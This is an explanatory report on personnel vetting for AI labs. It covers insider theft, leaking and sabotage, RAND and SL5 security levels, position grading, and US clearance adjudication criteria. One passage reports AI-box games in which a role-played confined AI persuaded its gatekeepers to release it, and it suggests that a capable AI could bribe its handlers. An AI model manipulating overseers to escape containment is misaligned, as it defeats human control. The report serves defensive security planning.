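# Vetting the people who handle sensitive AI material: loyalty and the means to build a system

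## What is protected, who handles it, and what is asked of them

Companies and governments that build advanced AI systems hold material that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, but they have to let some people see it to do their work. Researchers must train the models, testers must find out what the models can do, and someone must guard the servers. Vetting means collecting and judging information about these people to decide what access to grant, continue or withdraw. It is one part of personnel security, the measures an organisation takes to protect itself against harm from people it trusts.

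A demanding form of vetting requires anyone who handles the material to be loyal and to lack the means to build or run a system of the same kind, alone or for somebody else. How useful each requirement is depends a good deal on what the person gets to see.

### The material

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a vast amount of computing power, or compute, but running the model takes far less, so a thief who has the weights and suitable hardware can run it immediately. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the thief can train the model further for new purposes without repeating any of the original research.

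An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, such as a way of cleaning training data or a cheaper way of running a finished model. Conveying one can take anything from a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

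Someone who steals an insight needs compute, data and engineers to turn it into a system, but the insight lasts longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to use, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. Some insights take fewer resources to use. Techniques that engineers apply after the main training run are often cheap, and a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. For these insights, a rule against people with "the means" would exclude almost nobody or almost everybody, depending on how strictly one read it.

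Source code lies somewhere between weights and insights. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief of chip designs still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that others can repurpose quickly (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024)). That seems right for a training script that runs on rented machines, but less so for the software that ties thousands of specialised chips into one supercomputer, because that software is of little use without the chips.

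The protected material also includes models that the developer has not released, and their outputs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use their strongest systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, if they release them at all. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. The company then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A person with access to such a model can misuse it on the developer's own hardware, without stealing anything.

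The results of dangerous-capability tests are sensitive, but they are easy to overlook because they sound like routine paperwork. These tests measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In one trial, Anthropic compared people who worked on a virology protocol using a helpful-only Mythos Preview with people who had an older model or no AI. A full record of such a test may list the tasks on which the model helped most and the prompts that elicited that help. If a record includes working attacks on software, someone could use them until the software's makers fix the flaws.

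### The people

Researchers and engineers see the most of this material, but people outside the research team see it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that many techniques have to be shared with engineers and information-technology staff before anyone can apply them, and that some appear in slides for the leadership. Security staff can often see whatever they guard. Contractors, who are paid by another employer, do some of the work in all these roles.

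Some outsiders also have access to sensitive material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its public release. Government officials receive reports. California, New York and the European Union all have rules that bear on how developers manage the risks of their internal models, and Delaney and colleagues want companies to send regulators an annex on insider threats, covering access controls and vetting among other things. The annex would be confidential because a malicious insider could exploit the details. An official who read several companies' annexes would have details of each company's defences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, citing the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

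For vetting purposes, all of these people are analysts because their work requires them to read, test or handle sensitive AI material, whoever employs them. They do not all need equal scrutiny, and some security standards grade posts accordingly. Each outside check on a project makes misconduct within it harder, but also gives a few more people access to the material.

### What insiders do, and when they turn

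"Insider" has a narrow and a broad sense. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from personnel security, uses the narrow sense, in which an insider is a person who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. In 2023 the NPSA, Britain's technical authority for personnel security, switched to a definition that covers the whole workforce. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin finds the newer definition logical but worries that staff will take it to mean that no one can be trusted. The broad sense is the practical one for vetting, because nobody knows at the time of the decision who will betray the organisation's trust. For this purpose, an insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, deliberately or not.

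Theft means taking material for one's own use or to give to someone else. Delaney and colleagues single out the theft of weights because the developer loses all control of the model, and the new holder can train away its safety measures. Leaking means disclosing material to people with no right to it, such as a journalist or everyone online, and the leaker may sincerely believe that the public ought to know. Sabotage means doing damage from within, for example by undermining safety research or poisoning the data that will train the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect.

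The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put great weight on carelessness, which involves no bad intent. They said that employees give away information in casual conversation, in conference talks and at parties, and that technical controls alone cannot stop them. Loyalty offers little protection either, since a devoted employee who likes to talk about work may do more damage than a resentful one who keeps quiet.

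Insiders also differ in when they turn hostile and whether someone else prompts them. Some act on their own account. Others act for an outside party, such as a foreign state, that has recruited, directed or coerced them, and Martin and Mercer consider those backed by a capable state the most dangerous. An outside party can plant someone who joins with hostile intentions or approach someone who already works there. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active only after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. The true share of plants may be higher than the record suggests, since a well-trained plant is presumably harder to catch than an employee who drifts into wrongdoing. Even so, the pattern is a problem for any project that relies on checks at hiring, because even a thorough check cannot find an intention that the person has not yet formed.

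### The two conditions

Loyalty here means a disposition to use access only as the project permits, though people disagree about whether the loyalty should be to the project itself. The means are whatever a person would need besides the material to build a system: compute, money, skilled people, data and the missing parts of the method. Expected harm can be estimated, very roughly, as the chance that someone attempts misuse multiplied by the damage the attempt would cause. Loyalty lowers the chance and lack of means lowers the damage, so a project that requires both can tolerate some error in judging either.

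| | Lacks the means | Has the means |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyal** | The intended case. Carelessness, coercion and a later change of heart remain possible. | No wish to misuse access, but everything rests on that one judgement about character. |
| **Disloyal** | Cannot build a system alone. Can still leak, sabotage, misuse a model in place, or carry material to a sponsor. | Can take the material and put it to use directly. |

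A loyal analyst may also have the means to build a system. They might be a researcher with a wealthy investor for a friend and half a team ready to leave with them. This is not a problem as long as the assessment of their loyalty is correct and stays correct. If it is mistaken, or if the person changes, there is no second barrier to their building a system.

A disloyal analyst who lacks the means to build a system can still do harm in several ways. Sabotage and leaking require no compute of one's own, and a person who misuses an unreleased model in place uses the project's resources. A lack of means seems more likely to limit theft, and it often will if the thief acts alone. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who lacks the resources to exploit an insight can sell or transfer it to someone who has them. A thief with a sponsor is therefore limited by the sponsor's means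 rather than their own.

The second condition still helps against theft, though less than it first appears. An insider who needs a sponsor has to find one, communicate with it and agree on terms, and each step takes time and gives the security staff another chance to notice something. The condition also deals with the person who would never work for a foreign government but might well be tempted to start a company.

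Delaney and colleagues use a similar scheme of means, motive and opportunity. Their "motive" corresponds closely to loyalty. Their "means" is narrower, covering the technical capability to do the harm and hide it but not money or hardware. They expect safety arguments that rest on a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. The same worry applies to means in the wider sense, since a model that can write code and run experiments replaces some of the skilled colleagues a thief would otherwise have to recruit. "Opportunity" covers access controls and monitoring. A project can limit an analyst's opportunities but cannot remove them, because the analyst needs some access to do the job.

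Linwei Ding's case illustrates how quickly someone with access to sensitive files can gain the means to use them. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the original indictment alleged he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software behind Google's AI supercomputers, and one engineer on a salary could do very little with them. But by about June 2022 Ding was reportedly in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he was taking part in investor meetings by around December. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. That November he circulated a company document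 that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

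According to the prosecutors' dates, Ding started copying files about three years after joining and before the reported job talks. On that timeline, he was not a plant or, as far as the evidence shows, an ordinary recruit. An assessor who checked in the spring of 2022 whether he had the means to build a system would probably have found an engineer with no data centre or investors, and would have passed him.

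### Where the idea comes from

Personnel security developed around state secrets, particularly nuclear ones. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before that person could see restricted nuclear data. In the early 1950s, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing atomic-bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which officials actively investigated a candidate's life instead of only searching existing files. Fuchs could not have built a bomb by himself, but the Soviet state had the means to build one and needed what he knew. Martin calls "vetting" a tired Cold War term and complains that government uses it for nearly all of personnel security, while most people mean only checks before hiring. He also thinks that some of the field's customs have very little evidence behind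 them, which is a concern for AI projects that plan to borrow them.

Writers on AI safety came to the question of trusted personnel through containment, which means keeping a possibly dangerous AI in a sealed environment while people study it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that only a very small number of people need to deal with such a system directly, so a project can screen and train them carefully. It mentions espionage and the risk that an employee releases the AI on ideological grounds. It does not ask that these people lack the resources to build a system of their own.

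*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an undated paper on AI systems that only answer questions, briefly mentions choosing the least corruptible gatekeeper available, but treats this as insufficient without further controls. It cites informal evidence from typed conversations in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI. The volunteers he talked to stood to gain ten dollars if they kept him confined, yet he persuaded them to let him out in three games out of five. A far more capable system could offer much more than argument, and so could itself be the sponsor who supplies what the analyst lacks. The paper warns that altruism is no defence, because the AI might offer a world without poverty or war.

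## Deciding which posts need vetting and how much

Thorough vetting is slow and intrusive, and most people in a large AI company never have access to the model weights, so an organisation has to decide which posts justify vetting before it investigates anyone. Personnel officers call this step position designation. They estimate how much damage someone could do by abusing the post, then give it a grade that determines how thorough the vetting will be. The grade doesn't depend on who holds the post or how honest they are, so a lab can set it before advertising the job.

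*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that labs adapt government clearances, with several levels that determine which systems and weights a person may access. It ranks the idea tenth among its proposals by cost-effectiveness. Position designation grades each job by the access it requires, and the clearance levels then limit the access a person can be given. A lab needs both rules, because the grades will soon be wrong if managers can grant access without checking clearances.

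### How the US government grades posts

US agencies judge a post on two scales, risk and sensitivity. Risk, rated low, moderate or high, is the harm a person in the post could do to the public's trust in government. Sensitivity is the damage they could do to national security. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a US government guide, lists three grades of sensitivity: noncritical-sensitive for "significant or serious" damage, critical-sensitive for "exceptionally grave" damage and special-sensitive for "inestimable" damage. A post with no effect on national security is non-sensitive but can still be high risk, as it might be if its holder could divert a great deal of public money.

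The two grades together determine the level of investigation. The older system has five tiers, from tier 1 for low-risk, non-sensitive posts to tier 5 for critical-sensitive and special-sensitive posts, including those with access to Top Secret material. The government is now merging tiers 2 and 3 into a "moderate" tier and tiers 4 and 5 into a "high" one, so that vetted workers can move between agencies more easily. The change will probably take several years, according to the guide.

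In practice, agencies do not have to measure the difference between "exceptionally grave" and "inestimable" damage, which nobody can do, because the rules tie these words to particular kinds of access. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the special-sensitive grade covers posts in Top Secret special access programmes and any other post that the head of an agency thinks must rank above critical-sensitive. An AI lab could likewise ask whether the holder of a post can copy the weights, which is much easier to answer than how grave the damage would be.

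Agencies also separate eligibility from access. An agency may find someone eligible to see classified material but withhold the material until the person's work requires it. A lab could likewise keep a few vetted people in reserve, without active credentials, to cover for absent colleagues.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known grading scheme for AI companies applies to the whole organisation, not to individual posts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker the organisation should be able to stop. The research drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, but only two specialised in insider threats, so the scheme is probably better supported on computer security than on personnel.

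Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the SL definitions in their 2026 report on algorithmic insights. An SL1 organisation can probably stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. At SL3 the attacker is a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access. At SL4 the attacker is a group of about 100 people with a year, $10 million and the support of a state. The SL5 attacker has about 1,000 experts, some with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. The definition of SL5 is also worded more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

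RAND places insiders at SL3, which makes sense for a disgruntled employee who acts alone but understates the danger from one who works for the SL5 attacker. A state with $1 billion to spend could offer somebody $20 million, only 2 per cent of its budget. It could also use blackmail or seduction. Vetting against such an attacker therefore has to consider how much pressure a person could come under, as well as how honest they have been so far.

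The 2026 report has a parallel set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attackers. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | New measures for personnel |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | None. |
| ISL2 | Security training, a set procedure for people who leave, and protection for staff who report concerns. |
| ISL3 | Background screening for new hires in roles such as insight-heavy research and security; random spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour. |
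| ISL4 | Disclosure of relationships that could expose a person to pressure; approval for foreign travel; compulsory holidays and rotation of duties; remote work only from approved places; searches on leaving secure rooms. |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly living on site. |

Background screening starts only at ISL3, and from ISL4 the measures reach well into private life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably need to resist a given attacker, without recommending a particular level. They accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The experts they consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures were effective but costly, and disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

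### The SL5 Standard

A lab that aims for SL5, RAND's top security level, still has to decide how much vetting each member of staff needs. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has tried to turn that level into requirements that engineers and managers can follow. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, describe a technical group of about 100 people from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. The group aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so.

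Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard is dated March 2026. The task force released it as a preprint in May and updated its own edition on 4 June. It covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, special hardware and the ability to vet staff. The task force expects to revise it substantially.

Under the standard, a lab assigns every post one of five Sensitivity Levels, or SenLs, based on the post's access to the protected models and to the infrastructure that keeps them secure. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights, who work inside separate compartments. Every level requires disclosure forms, while interviews, contractual restrictions and the frequency of rescreening increase with the level.

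The grades differ most clearly in physical access. The standard places every system with network access to the protected material inside "Red Zones", windowless, shielded enclosures that only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and a supplier's engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Any operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

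These rules set a minimum size for the top grade. A lab that keeps two custodians in a Red Zone around the clock has to fill 336 hours of work a week, which takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks. That figure doesn't allow for holidays, illness or time spent escorting maintenance workers.

The standard leaves the exact boundaries of the grades to a separate framework document, and the scheme is still provisional. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the standard's section on vetting, describes vetting for the highest grades as an active area of research. It presents two routes, the Sensitivity Levels and a formal partnership in which a government investigates the staff.

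### A lab of 2,000 people

The grades depend heavily on how a company sets up its computers, as an invented lab of 2,000 people, including contractors, shows. An assessor ignores job titles and checks whether each person can copy the weights, disable safeguards such as the monitoring system or the model's safety filters, query unreleased models, or read the code. The assessor then gives the person the highest grade that any of these abilities calls for. The standard does not spell out the middle grades, so their boundaries here are illustrative.

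The assessor finds 450 people in the permission records who can copy the weights, but expected only the 25 custodians who run the storage systems at two sites. A shared research account lets 320 researchers download saved copies of every model. Another 60 administrators cannot open the files but can grant themselves permission to do so. An outside maintenance company has 35 technicians with full control of the machines, and ten executives have accounts that nobody ever restricted.

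The lab then tightens access. It lets the researchers run models but not download them, requires the administrators to get a second person's approval for any new permission, and no longer gives the technicians full control of the machines. The executives can still query models but can no longer copy them.

| Highest access the person has | Grade | Loose access | Tight access |
|---|---|---:|---:|
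| Can copy the weights | SenL-5 | 450 | 25 |
| Can disable safeguards | SenL-4 | 15 | 75 |
| Can query unreleased models or read training code | SenL-3 | 170 | 500 |
| Can read other internal code | SenL-2 | 565 | 600 |
| None of these | SenL-1 | 800 | 800 |

Suppose vetting one person costs $200 at SenL-1, $500 at SenL-2, $2,000 at SenL-3, $8,000 at SenL-4 and $20,000 at SenL-5. With loose access, the lab pays about $9.9 million, including $9 million for the top grade. With tight access, it pays about $2.6 million. These prices are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever the top grade costs many times more than the others.

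A company that spends billions on computing could afford either bill, but it would have more trouble finding the investigators. If each SenL-5 case takes one investigator two weeks, 450 cases would occupy 20 investigators for a working year of 45 weeks, while 25 cases would occupy roughly one. Vetting all 450 people would also require the lab to impose its strictest rules on 425 extra people, most of whom never wanted to copy the weights, and some of them would presumably leave.

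Limiting access also improves security more than better vetting easily could. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, independently of the others. Among 450 people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 36 per cent. Halving everyone's individual risk through better vetting would reduce that to about 20 per cent, while cutting the group to 25 people would reduce it to about 2.5 per cent with no improvement in vetting. A lab should therefore cut access before grading the posts.

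Some researchers need the weights to do their work, but RAND found that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full file, and that a copy-resistant interface can serve instead. This approach works less well for a model's design, because an engineer can remember it after leaving.

This exposes a weakness in grading posts only by access to models and infrastructure. Perhaps 40 of the 500 people at SenL-3 know most of the lab's training recipe. They cannot copy the weights, but a rival with enough compute might prefer any of them to a stolen model. Moving all 40 up to SenL-4 would cost another $240,000 at the invented prices, which seems well worth it. Changing permissions alone would not reduce their number, because they already know the recipe.

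### Common mistakes in grading

In the invented lab, 450 people could copy the weights. An assessor who relied on job titles would have found 345 of them, because "research scientist" and "weights custodian" sound sensitive. The assessor would have missed the other 105, who were administrators, maintenance contractors and executives.

According to the U.S. Army's *Designation of Sensitive and Public Trust Positions*, the US Defense Department grades each post by the criterion that best describes its main duties. This works when those duties involve the dangerous access, but it can miss a help-desk worker who mainly answers calls and can also reset a custodian's password.

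Alabama OIT's *Personnel Security Policy* (2025), written for the state's computer systems, forbids giving all personnel the same grade. For each security analyst, system custodian, administrator and security manager post, the employer must record which assets the holder is responsible for and what authority the holder needs to change source code or release updates. An AI lab that kept such a record would have most of what it needs to grade a post by its actual access.

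Contractors are easy to overlook because another company often keeps their personnel files. Federal agencies must use the *Position Designation System* (2017), a manual from the US government's personnel office (OPM), but it covers contractor posts only under certain conditions, such as when an agency's own policy authorises it. The SL5 Standard is stricter and assigns Sensitivity Levels to outside developers too. Omitting contractors can also mislead regulators. Delaney and colleagues suggest that AI companies cite their background checks for high-risk roles as evidence that their staff are unlikely to misuse a model. A company could truthfully report that it had checked everyone in a high-risk role, even if its list of those roles left out the maintenance contractors.

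Executives escape vetting because the people who assign the grades work for them. The OPM manual, by contrast, covers career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the US civil service. Having executives give up the ability to copy model weights, which they rarely need, is easier for a lab than investigating its founder.

Grades also go out of date. Under the SL5 Standard, a lab reviews them every year and whenever a post's duties or access change significantly. Reviewing them after such changes matters more in a fast-moving company. If the invented lab gives five more researchers temporary permission to copy weights each month and nobody withdraws it, the number of people with that access grows from 25 to 85 in a year. A system that alerts the security team to each new permission would catch these additions the same day, rather than at the next yearly review.

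Neither trigger is well suited to a change in the model itself. A researcher may keep the same duties and login from May to June but start using a new model that can break into computer networks, which makes the post more dangerous. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for only six weeks when it announced the model, so a yearly review could easily have come too late. A lab could close this gap by regrading posts whenever tests show that a new model has markedly more dangerous capabilities, before giving access to everyone who could use the old one.

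## Screening a person before giving access

After grading a post, an organisation investigates the person it wants to put there. The US federal government does this on a large scale and publishes the details, so proposals for AI companies tend to borrow from it. A company can fairly easily copy the questionnaire and interviews but not the government's access to official records, and state laws protecting job candidates complicate some of the other steps.

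### The federal procedure

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, RAND's guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes a procedure that begins with a conditional offer, which the agency can withdraw if the vetting goes badly. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency has to sponsor them.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire. For national-security posts this has usually been Standard Form 86, or SF-86, which covers topics such as past jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. The government has barely begun replacing its three vetting forms, which are more than 30 years old, with a single new one. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, records only about 300 completed copies of the new form between April and June 2026.

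Many applicants also give fingerprints, which the agency uses to confirm their identity and search criminal records. It checks their citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. A mistake about identity spoils every later check. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that a US inspector general's audit found the government had screened some airport workers using inaccurate identity information.

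Next, an investigator compares the questionnaire with records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant, referees and other contacts. The applicant's interview focuses on gaps and contradictions. The investigator then sends the file to an adjudicator, a trained official who decides the case by weighing the findings against written criteria. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination. A rejected applicant may be able to appeal.

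An AI company should probably have different people investigate a candidate and decide whether to grant access, and the hiring manager should do neither. A manager who has spent four months looking for a specialist in training large models will find it easy to excuse an odd gap in a candidate's employment history.

### Waiting times and provisional access

Federal vetting has become faster but is still slow. In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases took an average of 148 days from start to finish, down from 206 a year earlier, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The target is 75 days. Moderate-risk cases took 85 days, against a target of 40.

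Defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, puts the wait for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance at 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to adjudicate it. Adjudication takes just over half the time and begins after the investigators have finished, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the wait much.

These averages may mislead because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many people with complicated lives, such as those with relatives in several countries. The council has started to count every case, which raises the average length of a high-risk investigation from 67 days to 82. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), a supplement from the Performance Accountability Council, gives an average of 60 days, not 67, for the fastest 90 per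 cent of cases in what should be the same quarter. Older data have problems too. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

Slow clearance leaves posts unfilled. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A lab that relied on contractor clearances would miss the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for moving to SL5 by about two months, unless it began vetting people well before it decided to move.

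Automation may speed up screening. The agency that carries out most federal investigations is trying to use AI for what an official called "little tiny decisions", which then go to a human, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). Whole cases still take months by the council's figures, so any gain so far has probably been limited to parts of the process.

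For now, the government copes mainly by letting people start work before their vetting is finished. An agency can make a preliminary determination once it has a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and the results of the most productive checks. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Preliminary determinations take about 11 to 24 days on average, depending on the risk of the post.

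Granting access before an investigation is finished suits some AI posts much better than others. A new engineer who can read only ordinary code could do limited harm in the first two months. A custodian of model weights could copy them on the first day, and the lab could not recover the copies if the investigation found a problem in week ten. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires extra safeguards during provisional access but leaves the details to a separate document. A lab could let the newcomer query models but not download them, and have an approved colleague escort the newcomer in secure rooms.

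Provisional access also needs an end date that someone enforces. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months so that new White House staff could start work. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, describes an MS Now report that one aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process and repeatedly declined to begin it. The aide has since received a clearance. Britain's NPSA recommends in *Employment Screening* (2023) that employers finish screening before the person starts work, or as soon as possible afterwards. A lab can make provisional credentials expire automatically unless someone takes responsibility for extending them.

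### How adjudicators weigh the findings

US officials who decide on security clearances apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4. The guidelines come from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent. For each of 13 subjects, SEAD-4 explains the concern and lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may mitigate the concern. The table gives an example of mitigation for each subject and combines some related subjects.

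| Subject | What it is meant to predict | What may count in the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | Willingness to put another cause first | Not knowing a group's unlawful aims, and leaving on learning of them |
| Foreign influence | Divided loyalties, or pressure through relatives or property abroad | Casual and infrequent contact; deep, longstanding ties to the United States |
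| Foreign preference | Decisions that favour another country | A second citizenship that comes only from birth or parentage |
| Sexual behaviour | Blackmail; poor judgement | Nobody could still use the behaviour for coercion |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking | Correcting a false answer before anyone raises it |
| Finances | Temptation to raise money illegally; income from crime or spying | Debt caused by illness or job loss, which the person has handled responsibly |
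| Alcohol; drugs | Impaired judgement; disregard for the law | Successful treatment; a long time without problems |
| Psychological conditions | Impaired judgement or reliability | A treatable condition, and consistent treatment |
| Criminal conduct | Unwillingness to follow rules | Restitution; a good work record since the offence |
| Handling protected information; use of computers | Careless or deliberate security breaches | An accidental breach, reported promptly |
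| Outside activities | Conflicts of interest that lead to disclosure | Giving up the activity when told of the conflict |

The guidelines state that "there is no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators can look for signs of disloyalty, and if they find none, they can only infer that the person is probably loyal.

Adjudicators must also judge the whole person. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. They must weigh favourable facts as well as damaging ones, but any remaining doubt goes against the applicant. One serious problem or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal.

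A candidate for a custodian's post might owe $60,000, have a brother in a country known for economic espionage, and have once sent work files to a personal email account. An adjudicator who scored each item separately might treat each one as grounds for rejection. But the case for approval is fairly good if the debt came from a medical emergency and is being repaid, the candidate and the brother speak once a year, and the candidate reported the email the same afternoon.

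The same three facts could also be more worrying together than separately. If the candidate is hiding the debt and sends the brother money every month, a foreign intelligence service has someone who needs money, a way to pressure them, and evidence that they are careless with files. A points system would have trouble distinguishing these two candidates.

Hiding a debt would probably hurt an applicant's chances more than owing it. Under SEAD-4, refusing to answer questions truthfully normally leads to a denial. This makes sense because the investigation depends on what the applicant discloses, and a secret debt can be used for blackmail.

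SEAD-4 lets an adjudicator approve someone with conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. An AI company could use this option often, because it controls access so finely. It might let the indebted candidate maintain the storage system but require someone else to approve every copy.

Some rules leave no room for judgement. Agencies may not grant or renew eligibility for anyone who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully. They may not discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin and disability. They also may not hold mental-health counselling by itself against anyone. The counselling rule protects security as well as privacy, since staff who fear for their clearance are less likely to ask for help.

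### Evidence for the items

SEAD-4 gives a sensible reason for each item but cites no studies. To show that debt predicts theft, for example, a researcher would have to compare people who stole secrets with similar colleagues who did not. A list of spies who had debts would not be enough, because many honest people have debts.

The known cases are also a poor sample. Companies fear for their reputation and so seldom report insiders, according to *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), a forum post that draws on a RAND literature review. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies resist economic espionage, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony* (2026) that victims keep quiet to protect their share price and avoid Chinese retaliation. Any profile built from known cases therefore describes the insiders who were easiest to catch or whose employers chose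 to go public.

Past behaviour at work is probably the best-supported thing to check. The US standards agency NIST, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, refers to "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. This is a reason to speak to a candidate's former managers, but it is a stronger reason to pay attention to people after hiring them, because the trouble may not have started when they apply.

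Foreign ties are harder to assess because they may show how someone could pressure a candidate, but not how the candidate would respond. Lyons writes that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of state pressure, through threats to relatives and bans on leaving China. A candidate could answer every question honestly and still be at risk of coercion. Some candidates may also be unaware of the ties that matter most, since Lyons says that researchers who join foreign talent programmes often do not know that the sponsor works for the Chinese government.

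SEAD-4 treats unexplained wealth as a warning sign. This works reasonably well for civil servants on published salaries, but less well at an AI company, where a 28-year-old may own shares worth several million dollars. Investments in rival firms and unpaid advisory roles, which fall under outside activities, seem more informative there.

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* reports a correlation between deliberate insider acts and "dark" traits such as narcissism, deceitfulness and emotional coldness. Its summary recommends screening new hires for these traits, but the body of the post calls such screening impractical because candidates can mask them. The second view is more convincing, because a deceitful person has both the motive and the skill to give the desired answers on a personality test. A test could also flag ambitious researchers who promote themselves, and they are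 not rare in AI. The post suggests paying attention to employees' wellbeing instead, since heavy monitoring would reduce their trust and privacy.

### The private version

In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the federal process for companies. Everyone from SenL-1 to SenL-5 completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, which the company checks only against sources it can lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also conducts verified interviews with the candidate and referees to assess the candidate's character and reliability. "Verified" presumably means that the company confirms who the referees are and how they know the candidate.

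In the invented lab of 2,000 people, with access already tightened, 100 would need these interviews. All 2,000 would complete the form, including 800 who cannot read internal code. That seems excessive, although the checks on the lowest grade are lighter. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article about foreign employees at American labs, proposes a more graduated scheme. Most of these employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. Only the most sensitive roles would require a detailed questionnaire and criteria adapted from SEAD-4.

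Even the full private version lacks much of what a federal investigator can use:

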